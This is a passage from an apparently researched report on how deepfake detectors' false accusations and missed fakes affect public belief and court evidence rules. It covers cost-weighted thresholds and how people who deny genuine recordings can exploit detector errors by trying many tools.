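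People sometimes reject a machine's verdict even when it is right. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a study of lie detection, participants who saw the predictions of a model with 90% accuracy were right only 76% of the time, because they often overruled it. This reduced their accuracy, but the same tendency would protect true evidence when the model was wrong. People don't always resist, however. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) cites earlier work in which misleading model outputs pushed people towards wrong decisions about deepfakes.

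### How often people doubt real images without help

People call many real images fake even without a detection tool. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people sorted portraits in an online game. They labelled 44% of the real photographs and 52% of the AI-generated pictures as AI-generated. Pavão had picked the most convincing fakes from several attempts, and most of the volunteers came through personal and professional networks.

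The 44% is far above the 0–13% of real still images that the main commercial detectors flagged in audits, though the pictures were different. It can't be used to estimate how often people doubt photographs in a news feed, because half of the images in the game were fake and the players knew to look for fakes. People who submit a picture to a detector are often suspicious too, so the game may be a better guide to how they would judge it unaided.

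How an item looks affects how much people doubt it. The meta-analysis *Spotting false news and doubting true news* found that people were more sceptical of headlines shown with an image or in a social media format than of plain text. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) laid a faint, drifting copy of the picture over a real educational video about viruses. Viewers found the message less credible, although nobody had told them it was fake. Some detectors are also more likely to call real footage fake when it is degraded, so a wrong verdict will often confirm a suspicion the viewer already has.

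### Whether a correction restores belief

Feedback may improve people's judgment of fake videos more than of real ones. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), participants judged real and deepfaked videos, were told whether each was real or fake, and then judged the same videos again. Accuracy rose from 63% to 68% on one set and from 60% to 68% on the other. Almost all the gain came from catching more fakes, while the share of real videos that participants called fake hardly changed.

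After the feedback, participants still made about half of their original mistakes, and they got 18–20% of their originally correct judgements wrong. They may have forgotten some of the answers, or the feedback may have made them generally more suspicious. The mistakes were also their own, and people might more easily give up a verdict they had only accepted from a tool.

Some doubt fades without a correction. General messages about misinformation made Hoes and colleagues' American participants more sceptical of true claims, but the added scepticism had gone when they were surveyed again a week later. The effect of an accusation against a particular recording may last longer. In the Dutch experiment, the false deepfake accusation still had an effect after three days, though there was no follow-up at one week.

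Clark and Lewandowsky told participants at the end that the "deepfake" was real but didn't ask about guilt again, so their study can't show whether belief recovered. Research on other kinds of misinformation suggests that it might recover only partly. Spearing and colleagues explain that a correction can leave a gap in people's understanding of an event, which they may fill with the discredited information. On that account, a fact-checker who names the photographer, place and date should restore more belief than one who only says the tool was wrong, because people then learn where the picture came from, which the false verdict had put in doubt.

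### From a tool's error to lost belief

The strongest evidence is that a chatbot's wrong verdict lowers belief in a true written claim. Two teams found this with models released years apart. The evidence that falsely calling a real video a deepfake reduces its credibility is less consistent. The Dutch experiment found some loss of credibility, but Clark and Lewandowsky found a clear loss for only one of their two videos.

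The other links are mostly inferences. DeVerna and colleagues and He and colleagues tested headlines, while Clark and Lewandowsky used a warning in words, so none of these studies shows how much a detector's percentage would lower belief in a real photograph. A percentage might look more scientific than a warning in words, or it might be easier to ignore because it comes without reasons. It is also uncertain how much belief returns after a false verdict is retracted, and whether doubt about a picture changes what people think of the event it shows.

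The total damage also depends on how many people see the verdict. If one in ten viewers of a photograph also saw a false verdict, and their belief fell by the 12.75 points that DeVerna and colleagues measured, average belief among all viewers would fall by about 1.3 points. The loss could be much greater when users fill the replies with a chatbot's mistake, as they did under Bernie Sanders's photographs from Gaza.

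## When real evidence is called fake in court

A judge who doubts a genuine recording can keep the jury from seeing it, but the low bar for authentication in US federal courts makes that unlikely. Under Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. As the National Law Review explains, that evidence can come from a witness with knowledge, a comparison with an authenticated item, or distinctive features of the recording. The jury then decides how much weight to give the recording.

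### A cheap objection and an expensive answer

Saying that a recording might be a deepfake takes almost no effort. In an article on the International Criminal Court (ICC), Dashti lists what a full answer may require: the original file, the device, platform records, proof of who handled the file, specialist software, laboratory analysis and expert testimony. Even an objection that fails can delay a trial, force the other side to pay for experts and lead the judges to give the recording less weight. People outside the courtroom can also repeat the objection to deny what the recording shows.

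The cost can also hurt an honest objector, because a defendant who can't afford an expert or obtain the original file may be unable to show that a fake is fake. The law professor Rebecca Delfino warned of such inequities in *Deepfake Evidence Battles May Exacerbate Justice Inequities* (2025). Requiring full forensic proof for every file would exclude evidence from witnesses who can't pay for it, but ignoring objections until someone proves forgery would favour the side that can afford a laboratory. Dashti gives no figures for these costs, so it is uncertain how unequal they are in a typical case.

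### How judges have responded

In *Lee v. City of Troy*, a federal case in New York State, the defence lawyer told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defence won, but in 2021 the court reversed the judgment because lawyers may not make such unsupported claims to a jury. Jesse Furman, the judge who chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, attached a draft note to his *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). The note cites the ruling as a sign that judges can already control such arguments. They can, but in this case the plaintiff got a remedy only after losing a trial.

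The same note cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which an appeals court upheld a trial judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easily anyone can fake a text message. The defence had not connected the demonstration to the messages in the case.

In July 2025 Hany Farid predicted that lawyers would claim authentic police body-camera footage had been tampered with, and he told Axios that this could work where people distrust the police (*Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence*, 2025). An Ontario court rejected such a claim the same year in *R. v. Medow*. The court accepted that deepfake technology exists and is improving but found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the footage, according to the lawyer Kyla Lee (*What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, 2026).

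The Canadian Judicial Council discusses *Medow* in non-binding guidelines for judges. Mach (2026) reported their release in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*. The guidelines call the tactic the "deepfake defence" and advise judges to decide such a claim on the rest of the evidence, without accepting it merely because the technology exists or dismissing it out of hand.

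In an American case discussed by Furman's committee, a defendant said that a video of him committing a sexual assault was a deepfake. The court let the jury decide how much weight to give the video rather than excluding it. That approach keeps genuine evidence in the trial but lets the defendant continue to call it fake in front of the jurors.

A New York appeals court excluded a video as a deepfake that the proponent had not properly authenticated. A dissenting judge objected that the majority was in effect requiring proponents to prove in every case that a video is not a deepfake. The committee's minutes don't establish whether the video was genuine, so the ruling can't be counted as a false accusation.

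### The proposal for the International Criminal Court

No ICC chamber has yet decided a fully developed deepfake objection. Dashti proposes a three-stage procedure for when one arises.

The party offering a file as evidence first explains where it came from, who collected and stored it, and why it is reliable enough for its purpose. They also disclose any known AI editing and any available credentials, watermarks or platform labels. A picture used as background needs less support than a lone recording of a commander ordering a crime. Nobody has to run every exhibit through a detector.

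The objector must then give a reason specific to this file, such as inconsistent metadata, a missing original, conflicting versions or a visible anomaly. Saying that videos can be faked isn't enough. If the other side holds the original file, the judges should consider ordering its disclosure before rejecting the objection as too vague.

If the objector gives such a reason, the judges examine the recording more closely, in proportion to its importance and the seriousness of the doubt. They might ask for a better copy, allow questions about how investigators collected the file, or order expert analysis. They can also give the recording less weight. Dashti would exclude a recording only in exceptional cases, when it is central and a serious doubt remains unresolved.

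Dashti applies this to the 2017 arrest warrant for Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, which relied on social media videos of alleged executions in Libya. Prosecutors using such videos at trial would have to show when and where each was filmed, how it was uploaded and preserved, and what other evidence supports it. The defence could challenge a video by pointing to an unexplained edit, but not simply by replying that execution videos can be fabricated.

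### Does the objector's duty reverse the burden of proof?

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the ICC, protects accused people from "any reversal of the burden of proof or any onus of rebuttal". A rule that requires the accused to explain why a video might be fake could seem to violate this protection.

Dashti argues that requiring an objector to identify a problem with a recording, but not prove it, doesn't shift the burden of proof to the accused. The requirement decides only whether the judges look more closely at the recording, not whether the accused is guilty. An accused person who identifies no problem can still cross-examine witnesses and argue that the recording deserves little weight. The prosecution must meet the same requirement when it challenges defence evidence. Dashti also compares the duty to the court's Rule 79, under which the defence must give notice of an alibi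 but does not have to prove innocence.

The point about equal treatment is weak because the treaty's protection belongs to the accused, so putting the same duty on the prosecution can't make up for a breach. The comparison with an alibi isn't close either. Dashti concedes that an alibi is a defence, whereas calling a video fake is an objection to evidence. Accused people can also say where they were, but they may know nothing about how a stranger made a video.

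The hardest case for the proposal is an innocent person who knows the event never happened but can't point to a defect in a flawless fake. If a simple denial were enough to trigger closer review, every accused person could trigger it. But requiring more might leave the person with the best reason to object without a review, and offering a sworn denial could mean giving up the right to silence. Dashti's examples of sufficient reasons don't include a denial, but they do include a lack of other evidence to support a central recording. That would help in some of these cases, but not when the forger has also planted supporting material.

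Dashti's argument mostly holds, because the prosecution must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and judges can discount a poorly supported video without finding a flaw in it. But it depends on keeping the threshold for hearing the accused low. Dashti accepts that requiring the accused to produce expert evidence first would come close to what the treaty forbids.

### Detector scores and missing credentials

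Under Dashti's proposal, a detector's result could prompt a closer look at a recording but could not settle whether it is fake. A screenshot showing only a score would not be enough to support an objection, but a documented alert about a particular face or stretch of audio might be.

The legal scholar Anne Hausknecht, whose work Dashti draws on, gives three reasons for caution about detectors. A detector's training data may not represent the material in the case, experts have not agreed on a threshold for calling something fake, and results are less certain on unfamiliar material. Footage of war crimes is often noisy, low-resolution and not in English, and compression can add false positives. Dashti therefore wants judges to ask which file was tested, which version of the tool produced the score, what the threshold was, and how often the tool makes each kind of error on comparable material.

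The last of these questions will often have no good answer for commercial tools. In the audits, AI or Not wrongly flagged a far larger share of real videos than of real photographs, so an error rate measured on one kind of material can be badly wrong for another.

Dashti's list of questions also leaves out how many other tools the objector tried. Judges could require objectors to disclose every result, so that they can't present only the one that suits them.

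Dashti treats missing provenance credentials as ordinarily neutral, especially for older or reposted footage and footage from war zones. A missing credential matters only if the file should reasonably have had one or there are signs that someone removed it. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose that 2% of the videos offered as evidence from a war are fake, that no fake has a credential, and that only 1% of the genuine videos have one. The lack of a credential then raises the chance that a video is fake from 2% to just 2.02%. If 90% of the genuine videos had credentials, the chance would rise to 17%. In the first example, a court that required credentials would exclude 99% of the genuine videos.

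### The US draft on fabricated evidence

The advisory committee has drafted a Rule 901(c) for claims that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item of evidence. The party making the claim would have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find it true. The party offering the item would then have to convince the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than the current rule sets.

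Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and the scholar Maura Grossman have proposed a rival rule, quoted in NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025). Under it, once the objector makes a similar showing, the court admits the evidence only if its value as proof outweighs its prejudicial effect on the objector.

| Approach | What the objector must supply | What the proponent must show |
|---|---|---|
| Current Rule 901(a) | Nothing | Enough for a reasonable jury to find the item authentic |
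| Draft Rule 901(c) | Enough evidence to support a finding of AI fabrication | That the item is more likely than not authentic |
| Grimm and Grossman | Enough for a jury to find AI alteration or fabrication | That its value as proof outweighs its prejudicial effect |
| Dashti | A concrete reason specific to the file | Whatever a proportionate review requires |

Draft Rule 901(c) would protect genuine recordings from unsupported claims that they are fake, but it would make them easier to exclude once an objector had some evidence of fakery. In a Virginia case, a federal court held that a witness's testimony was enough to authenticate a video despite a credible deepfake challenge. The committee's reporter, law professor Daniel Capra, said the draft rule would change that result, because a witness who merely recognises the people in a video can't tell whether it is fake.

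That reasoning is sound for a bystander but much weaker for the person who filmed the event. Yet the draft note says that testimony from a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough, and it makes no exception for the person who filmed. If a judge accepted a detector's mistaken result as grounds for an inquiry, an honest witness who filmed alone could therefore have genuine evidence excluded.

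The committee members disagreed about how easily an objector could trigger an inquiry. Furman suggested that a defendant might need only a sworn statement that he wasn't the person in the video. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Department of Justice asked how anyone could make the required showing if AI fakes are undetectable. Capra replied that other signs could reveal a fake, such as the device it came from or its placement among genuine items. Shapiro also warned that the rule could encourage deepfake claims, delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely.

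The committee decided in May 2026 not to publish the draft for comment, mainly because few courts had faced the problem. Only 15 (1.6%) of the 931 federal trial judges who answered a survey had encountered a deepfake challenge. The response rate was 45%. The survey counted judges rather than cases, and it can't show how many of the challenged items were genuine. Among the judges who had not faced a challenge, 82% said they would require some initial showing before considering one, and a narrow majority wanted the rules amended.

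The rule could not have taken effect before December 2028, even if the committee had published the draft in the summer of 2026. The committee instead planned to consult technical experts and trial lawyers at its autumn meeting, and expected this to delay the rule by a year. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence.

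### Fakes offered as genuine

Courts also risk accepting fake evidence as real. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, a party submitted a video of a supposed witness as genuine evidence. Judge Victoria Kolakowski recognised the video as a deepfake after noticing its monotone voice, fuzzy face and repetitive twitching, flaws that a better fake might not have had. Risk & Insurance's *AI-Generated Evidence Reaches Courts, Judges Sound Alarm*, which relays NBC News, describes it as apparently the first AI deepfake video submitted as authentic evidence.

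In Texas, a confidential informant gave the government fabricated recordings that led to a federal indictment. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed without a public explanation. The fabrication came out in open court when the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice, according to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026). Nobody has established that the informant used AI. But the case shows that a missed fake can do serious harm before a trial begins, since the rules on admitting evidence at trial did not prevent the indictment.

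The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn argued in 2020 that courts should not panic about deepfakes. As Dashti summarises her position, courts already have authentication requirements, expert evidence, cross-examination and sanctions. Several members of Furman's committee similarly argued that judges have long dealt with forgeries and that knowingly offering a fake in court is a crime. Shapiro said prosecutors and courts had been handling edited images for years.

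Furman replied that AI fakes are easier to make and harder to detect than older forgeries, and that a vivid video can have an outsized effect on a jury. In October 2026 OpenAI and Meta also warned that deepfakes could challenge the courts, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026).

Pfefferkorn's view is more convincing for genuine evidence than for fakes. The low bar in Rule 901(a) makes it hard for an unsupported accusation to keep a real recording out, and judges in *Peterson* and the Troy case used existing powers to stop baseless doubt. But the same low bar would let in a good fake if a witness sincerely vouched for it. Raising the bar would exclude more fakes, but also some genuine recordings whose owners can't prove their origin.

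### When a party offers a detector's score

The advisory committee's other draft, Rule 707, would affect detectors more directly. The version published in August 2025 would require "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert to meet the same reliability standards as expert testimony. Of the 59 written comments received by the deadline, three supported the rule without qualification, 27 supported it with revisions and 27 opposed it.

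In May 2026 the committee narrowed the draft to AI and added that the proponent must ordinarily provide an expert. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as validation studies showing a low error rate. Under the accompanying note, judges should consider whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, whether outsiders have evaluated it and whether its result can be reproduced. The committee put this draft on hold too, pending the same consultation with experts.

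Furman gives the example of facial recognition results presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button". A screenshot of a detection website's score, offered by someone who only uploaded the file, is similar. The new Rule 707 should therefore make it hard to put such a score before a jury. But the rule's title limits it to evidence presented at trial, and the evidence rules generally don't bind judges deciding preliminary questions. An objector might be able to use a detector's score to support a Rule 901(c) challenge before trial without meeting Rule 707's reliability test.

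Little is known about how often courts rely on detectors, and nobody appears to have measured how often the results courts receive are wrong. Kolakowski identified the fake video in *Mendones* from its visible and audible flaws, and Brinsa found no public sign that a forensic examination exposed the Texas fabrication. Capra told the committee that even the companies developing AI had found no reliable way to detect AI-generated fabrications.

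A judge who received a detector's score would need to know how common fakes are among comparable recordings, as well as the tool's advertised accuracy. If fakes are rare, most of the recordings that even a good detector flags will be authentic, so a flag alone should not be enough to open an inquiry under draft Rule 901(c).

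## The arithmetic of weighing false accusations against missed fakes

A judge who knows how rare fakes are and how often a detector errs must still decide which error is worse. Let C_accusation be the cost of a false accusation and C_miss the cost of a missed fake, in whatever unit suits the harm. As before, F is the false-positive rate, M the miss rate and P the prevalence. A share 1 − P of the items are real, and the tool wrongly accuses a fraction F of them. A share P are fake, and it misses a fraction M of those. The expected cost per item is therefore:

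**C_accusation × F × (1 − P) + C_miss × M × P**

Researchers who build systems to recognise people by voice have long used this sum. *Cost Sensitive Optimization of Deepfake Detector* (2020) applied it to deepfakes, with prevalence set at 10%, 5% or 1%. The paper also noted that researchers usually set both costs to one.

The formula also shows when using a tool does more harm than accepting everything as real, which would cause an average harm of C_miss × P per item. When 2% of items are fake, the detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real items prevents 180 misses in every 10,000 items but adds 490 false accusations. It is therefore worth using only if a miss is at least 2.7 times as bad as a false accusation. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) suggested that fewer than one video in a million might be a deepfake in ordinary traffic. At one in a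 million, a miss would have to be about 56,000 times as bad.

### When to call one item fake

Now take a single item that has a probability p of being fake. Calling it fake has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_accusation, because the accusation does harm only if the item is real. Calling it real has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to choose the verdict with the lower expected cost. "Fake" is the cheaper verdict when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_accusation, which rearranges to:

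**p > C_accusation ÷ (C_accusation + C_miss)**

Only the ratio of the two costs matters.

| Cost of a false accusation : cost of a miss | Call the item fake above this probability | Score needed if the detector was calibrated on half-fake material but 2% of items are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 9:1 | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 1:9 | 0.1 | 0.84 |

At 9:1, the rule classifies an item as real even when it is 80% likely to be fake, while at 1:9 it classifies an item as fake even when it is 80% likely to be real. Elkan makes the same point about banks, which can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

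The harms of the two errors should be measured from a common baseline. Elkan found a contradiction in a widely used table of costs for bank loans, which counted lost profit in one cell and lost principal in another, using different baselines. Here, the harm of a false accusation should be how much worse it is to call a real photograph fake than to call it real, and the harm of a miss should be how much worse it is to pass a fake than to expose it.

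The rule also needs calibrated probabilities. A detector is calibrated if 90% of the items it scores at 0.9 are fake, 60% of those it scores at 0.6, and likewise for other scores. Scores calibrated for one mix of real and fake items are wrong for another. Elkan derives the correction, and the last column of the table applies it. Even someone who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false accusation should not call an item fake on a score below 0.84 if fakes are that rare. Under the same assumptions, Hive's score of 96.9% for Netanyahu's café video meant a 39% chance that the video was fake. That is enough to call it fake if a miss is nine times as bad as a false accusation, but not if the two are equally bad.

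The correction works only if the mix of real and fake items has changed but the items themselves have not. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a detector's stated confidence differed from its observed accuracy by only about one percentage point on average in one test. But the researchers report that every file they passed through their own re-encoder was labelled fake, including real photographs, and no adjustment for prevalence could fix that. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) explains that overconfident errors are especially dangerous because a newsroom or platform that reviews only uncertain cases will never recheck them.

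Choosing the threshold by experiment can help. In *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive* (2006), Sheng and Ling compared the theoretical threshold with the one that gave the lowest total cost on labelled examples. The second method clearly did better on nine of 12 datasets, none of which involved detecting fake media. A newsroom could do the same with a few hundred files like those it normally receives, if it knew which were authentic.

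### Choosing between two tools

In NewsGuard's audit, Sightengine wrongly flagged none of the 15 real photographs and missed ten of the 15 heavily edited ones. AI or Not wrongly flagged one real photograph and missed nothing. Per item, Sightengine therefore costs C_miss × 10/15 × P, and AI or Not costs C_accusation × 1/15 × (1 − P). The two are equal when:

**C_accusation ÷ C_miss = 10P ÷ (1 − P)**

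| Out of 10,000 items | 2% fake | 50% fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes that Sightengine misses | 133 | 3,333 |
| Real items that AI or Not accuses | 653 | 333 |
| Tools cost the same if one false accusation is as bad as | 0.2 misses | 10 misses |

Someone who considers the two errors equally bad should prefer Sightengine when fewer than one item in 11 is fake, and AI or Not when fakes are more common. Choosing a tool requires both an estimate of how common fakes are and a judgment of how bad one error is relative to the other.

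The samples are far too small to base a software purchase on. If AI or Not had cleared the one real photograph it wrongly flagged, or Sightengine had wrongly flagged one of the 15, the tools would have had the same false-positive rate, and AI or Not would have been better at every prevalence of fakes and every weighting of the two errors. On the documents and screenshots in SynCred-Bench, a much larger test, Sightengine did slightly better than AI or Not on both errors, so no weighting would have favoured AI or Not.

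*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a steadier comparison because it is larger. It tested 24 models on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of related subjects. MiniMax-M3 caught 369 of the fakes and Gemini-3.8-Flash caught 360, but MiniMax wrongly flagged 106 real photographs and Gemini flagged ten. If half the images are fake, MiniMax is the better choice only for someone who thinks a miss is at least ten times as bad as a false accusation. If 2% are fake, they would have to think it nearly 500 times as bad. Luck could explain the nine extra fakes that MiniMax caught, but not its 96 extra false accusations.

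### How each error helps a liar

False accusations and misses both weaken a tool's verdicts as evidence, and a liar can exploit either weakness. Bayes' rule makes this easy to calculate with odds. A 2% chance that an item is fake means odds of 1 to 49. A "fake" verdict multiplies the odds of fakery by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, (1 − M) ÷ F. A "real" verdict multiplies the odds of authenticity by (1 − F) ÷ M. For a detector that catches 90% of fakes:

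| False-positive rate | A "fake" verdict multiplies the odds of fakery by | A "real" verdict multiplies the odds of authenticity by |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 9.5 |
| 40% | 2.25 | 6 |

At 2% prevalence, a "fake" verdict from the first detector raises the chance that an item is fake to 27%, while one from the second raises it to only 4%. False accusations therefore make the tool's true accusations less credible, and a journalist who uses it to expose a real fake has weaker evidence.

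How much a less reliable detector helps a liar depends on whether the audience knows the error rates. Someone trying to discredit a genuine recording is eight times as likely to get a "fake" verdict from the second detector as from the first. An audience that knew the error rates would give each of the second detector's "fake" verdicts an eighth of the weight. Most audiences don't know them, so the less reliable detector helps the liar more.

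Missed fakes help people who falsely deny genuine recordings in a different way, by making a detector's "real" verdict less convincing. Suppose a politician denies a genuine recording, and the public thinks there is a 50% chance it is real. A "real" verdict from the detector with 5% false positives raises that to 90%. If the detector caught only 30% of fakes, the same verdict would raise it to only 58%, and the politician could fairly answer that the tool would probably have passed a fake as well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes a similar calculation for a setting where 30% of political recordings are synthetic. A recording that passes a detector with a 90% detection rate is 96% likely to be genuine. With a 70% detection rate, the figure is 88%, so the chance that the recording is fake nearly triples, from about 4% to 12%.

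Current models are much better at supporting an accusation than at rebutting one. The error counts that Yu and colleagues report imply these multipliers:

| Model | A "fake" verdict multiplies the odds of fakery by | A "real" verdict multiplies the odds of authenticity by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 38 | 2.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| FakeVLM | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Gemini had the best overall result of the 24 models, yet its "real" verdict would raise an undecided viewer's confidence that a picture is genuine only from 50% to 71%. These fakes were unusually hard to detect, so a "real" verdict might be stronger evidence when the likely fakes are ordinary ones. The genuine photographs came with credits or archive records, so a "fake" verdict might be weaker evidence when the picture is from a witness's phone and has been forwarded many times.

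Forensic scientists call such a multiplier a likelihood ratio. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) recommends that the examiner report this ratio and that the court decide how likely a fake was before the analysis and how harmful each error would be. This would stop a software company from settling those questions by choosing a threshold. The ratio still isn't easy to obtain, however, and *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) says the right way to estimate one is controversial.

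### Harm to other people

A wrong answer may do little harm to the person who asks whether a photograph is real. When Grok wrongly said that pictures of starving children in Gaza were taken elsewhere, it mainly harmed the families, the photographers and the people who had shared the pictures. Suppose either error does one unit of harm to the person asking, and a false accusation does another eight to everyone else. The threshold for calling a photograph fake would then be a probability of 0.5 if only the asker's harm counted, and 0.9 if everyone's did.

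The same reasoning can lower the threshold. A fabricated recording of someone committing a crime harms that person if a tool passes it as real. Counting that harm as eight extra units for a missed fake would lower the threshold to 0.1. The right threshold therefore depends on what the item shows and who could suffer, so no single setting in a public tool can suit every picture.

**Publicity.** The harm from an error also grows with its audience. In the example with 50% prevalence, Sightengine's misses outnumber AI or Not's false accusations by ten to one. Assuming that misleading one person is equally bad in both cases, the two tools would do equal harm if each false accusation reached ten times as many people as each missed fake. Someone who wants to discredit a recording has a reason to publicise a "fake" verdict. But a convincing fake can also draw millions of views, so accounting for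 audience size could add weight to either kind of error.

Prevalence can also change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that campaigns choose how much synthetic material to produce. If forgers learn that a popular tool misses most fakes, they have more reason to make them, and a calculation based on last year's prevalence will understate the harm from those misses.

### Asking until a tool says "fake"

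The cost formula assumes one verdict per item, but someone determined to discredit a real photograph can try several tools. With five independent tools that each wrongly flag 5% of real photographs, the chance of at least one "fake" verdict is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. With 20 tools it is 64%.

Actual tools differ in their error rates. If the five tools in NewsGuard's audit made errors independently, the chance that all five would clear a real photograph would be 1 × 1 × 14/15 × 12/15 × 9/15, or 45%. The denier would then succeed with 55% of the photographs, or about eight of the 15. The true number was between six and ten.

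Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, provides a better test. Ali checked 200 genuine photographs, uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014, with five tools: three open detectors, Hive and OpenAI's watermark check. One open detector flagged 19% of the photographs, another flagged 11%, and the other three tools flagged none. At least one tool flagged 28%, as expected if the tools' errors were independent. But in a larger set of 2,000 photographs, 33 were flagged by at least two of the three open detectors, compared with the roughly 19 that independence would predict.

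The tools' errors may not be independent, because one property of a file can mislead several tools at once. Suppose that 10% of real photographs are badly compressed, and that each of five tools flags 41% of those but only 1% of the others. Each tool still has an overall false-positive rate of 5%.

| Real photographs flagged by | Errors independent | Errors concentrated on compressed photographs |
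|---|---|---|
| At least one of five tools | 23% | 14% |
| At least two of five tools | 2% | 7% |

The denier succeeds with fewer photographs overall, but is three times as likely to find two tools that both call a photograph fake, which looks like confirmation. For a badly compressed photograph, the chance of at least one "fake" verdict is 93%. A witness whose only copy has passed through several messaging groups faces that risk, which the 5% average does not reflect.

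Tools can also share parts, training data or a maker. Singh and colleagues found that two versions of one detector disagreed on only 14% of images, compared with 34% for the average pair of scores in their system. All three versions of that detector failed to return a score on a one-pixel image and a very thin one. They compare these joint failures with a classic software engineering finding that programs written separately for the same job fail together more often than chance would predict.

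Misses seem to overlap more than false accusations do. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran two text detectors on 1.77 million human-written web pages. Both flagged 5,278 of them, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. On AI-written text, though, their misses were moderately correlated (0.27 in one collection and 0.18 in another). The overlap is far greater among the eight general-purpose AI models that Yu and colleagues tested. All eight missed 89 of the 600 fakes, compared with about two expected if their misses were independent.

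Unanimous clearance is therefore much weaker evidence of authenticity than it appears. A reader who treated those eight models as independent would multiply the odds of authenticity by about 240 when all of them classified a photograph as real. The true multiplier was at most 5.6, because 15% of the fakes were passed by all eight models, and no more than 83% of the real photographs can have been. Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models were more likely to agree when both were wrong.

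Requiring two tools to agree before calling anything fake would make it harder for a denier to discredit real evidence by trying many tools. In Ali's 200 photographs, the rule cut false accusations from 28% to 2%, while the share of fakes caught fell only from 98% to 91.5%. If half the items are fake, the rule is worthwhile unless a miss is more than four times as bad as a false accusation. But all the fakes came from one image generator, which Hive had apparently learned to recognise. The rule also weakens as the choice of tools grows. If 20 independent tools each wrongly flagged 5% of real photographs, at least two would flag the same real photograph 26% of the time.

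### Choosing what to show

Someone who wants to deny that evidence is authentic can try several detection tools and report only the results that support the denial. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, studies a theoretical version of this situation, in which a person runs tests in private and can prove each result they show, but cannot prove that they have shown them all. A sensible audience should discount the results it sees because, as *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) notes, it may suspect that others exist.

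For the detector with 90% detection and 5% false positives, a denier's screenshot of a "fake" verdict multiplies the odds of fakery by 18 if the denier chose one tool in advance and used only that. At 2% prevalence, the chance of fakery is then 27%. If the denier would have tried up to five such tools, all independent, and shown any "fake" verdict, a fake would almost certainly produce one, but so would 23% of real photographs. The multiplier drops to 4.4 and the chance of fakery to 8%. With 20 tools the chance is 3%, so the screenshot is almost worthless as evidence.

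A denier can also choose which copy of the file to test. Re-saving a genuine photograph might be enough to make a detector like the one in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* call it fake. A forger can likewise choose a copy to get a fake cleared. When Yu and colleagues cropped 12 posts to remove both a sign of AI generation, such as a watermark, and the text describing the claim, the share of fakes that the general-purpose models caught fell by 45 percentage points. The full multiplier of 18 therefore applies only when someone with no stake in the answer chooses both the tool and the copy before seeing any result.

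## How evaluations weigh the two errors now, and the rival proposals

Most evaluations of detectors do not specify how bad each error is, but their scores still weight the two errors. Accuracy on a test set that is half fake equals 1 − (F + M) ÷ 2, where F is the false-positive rate and M is the miss rate. A rise of one percentage point in either rate therefore lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. This weighting is right if the two errors do equal harm and half of the items people check are fake.

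Using the same ranking to choose a tool for material that is 2% fake implies a weighting that few people who choose by accuracy can have intended. Such material has 49 real items for every fake, so one extra percentage point on the false-positive rate produces 49 times as many errors as one extra point on the miss rate. Weighting the two rates equally therefore means treating a missed fake as 49 times as bad as a false accusation. The ranking from Purdue University's political images, 200 of which were fake and 32 real, would imply a ratio of about 300 to 1 for the same material.

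ROC-AUC has a different problem. It averages a detector's performance over every possible threshold, including ones nobody would use. Two detectors could both have an ROC-AUC of 0.90 but make different errors. Detector A can't distinguish a fifth of the fakes from real photographs, but rates the other fakes as more likely to be fake than any real photograph. Detector B can't distinguish a fifth of the real photographs, perhaps the blurred ones, from fakes, but rates the other real photographs as less likely to be fake than any actual fake.

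| Real photographs flagged | Fakes A catches | Fakes B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5% |
| 5% | 81% | 25% |
| 20% | 84% | 100% |

A newsroom that can tolerate few false accusations needs A, and a bank that reviews every flag by hand might prefer B, but A and B have the same ROC-AUC. Gushchin and colleagues made ROC-AUC the main score for REALIS to avoid choosing a threshold for each detector. They also urge readers to check detection rates alongside false positives, because of cases like the detector that scored 0.92 but caught only 35% of one generator's images.

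### Fixing the false-positive rate in advance

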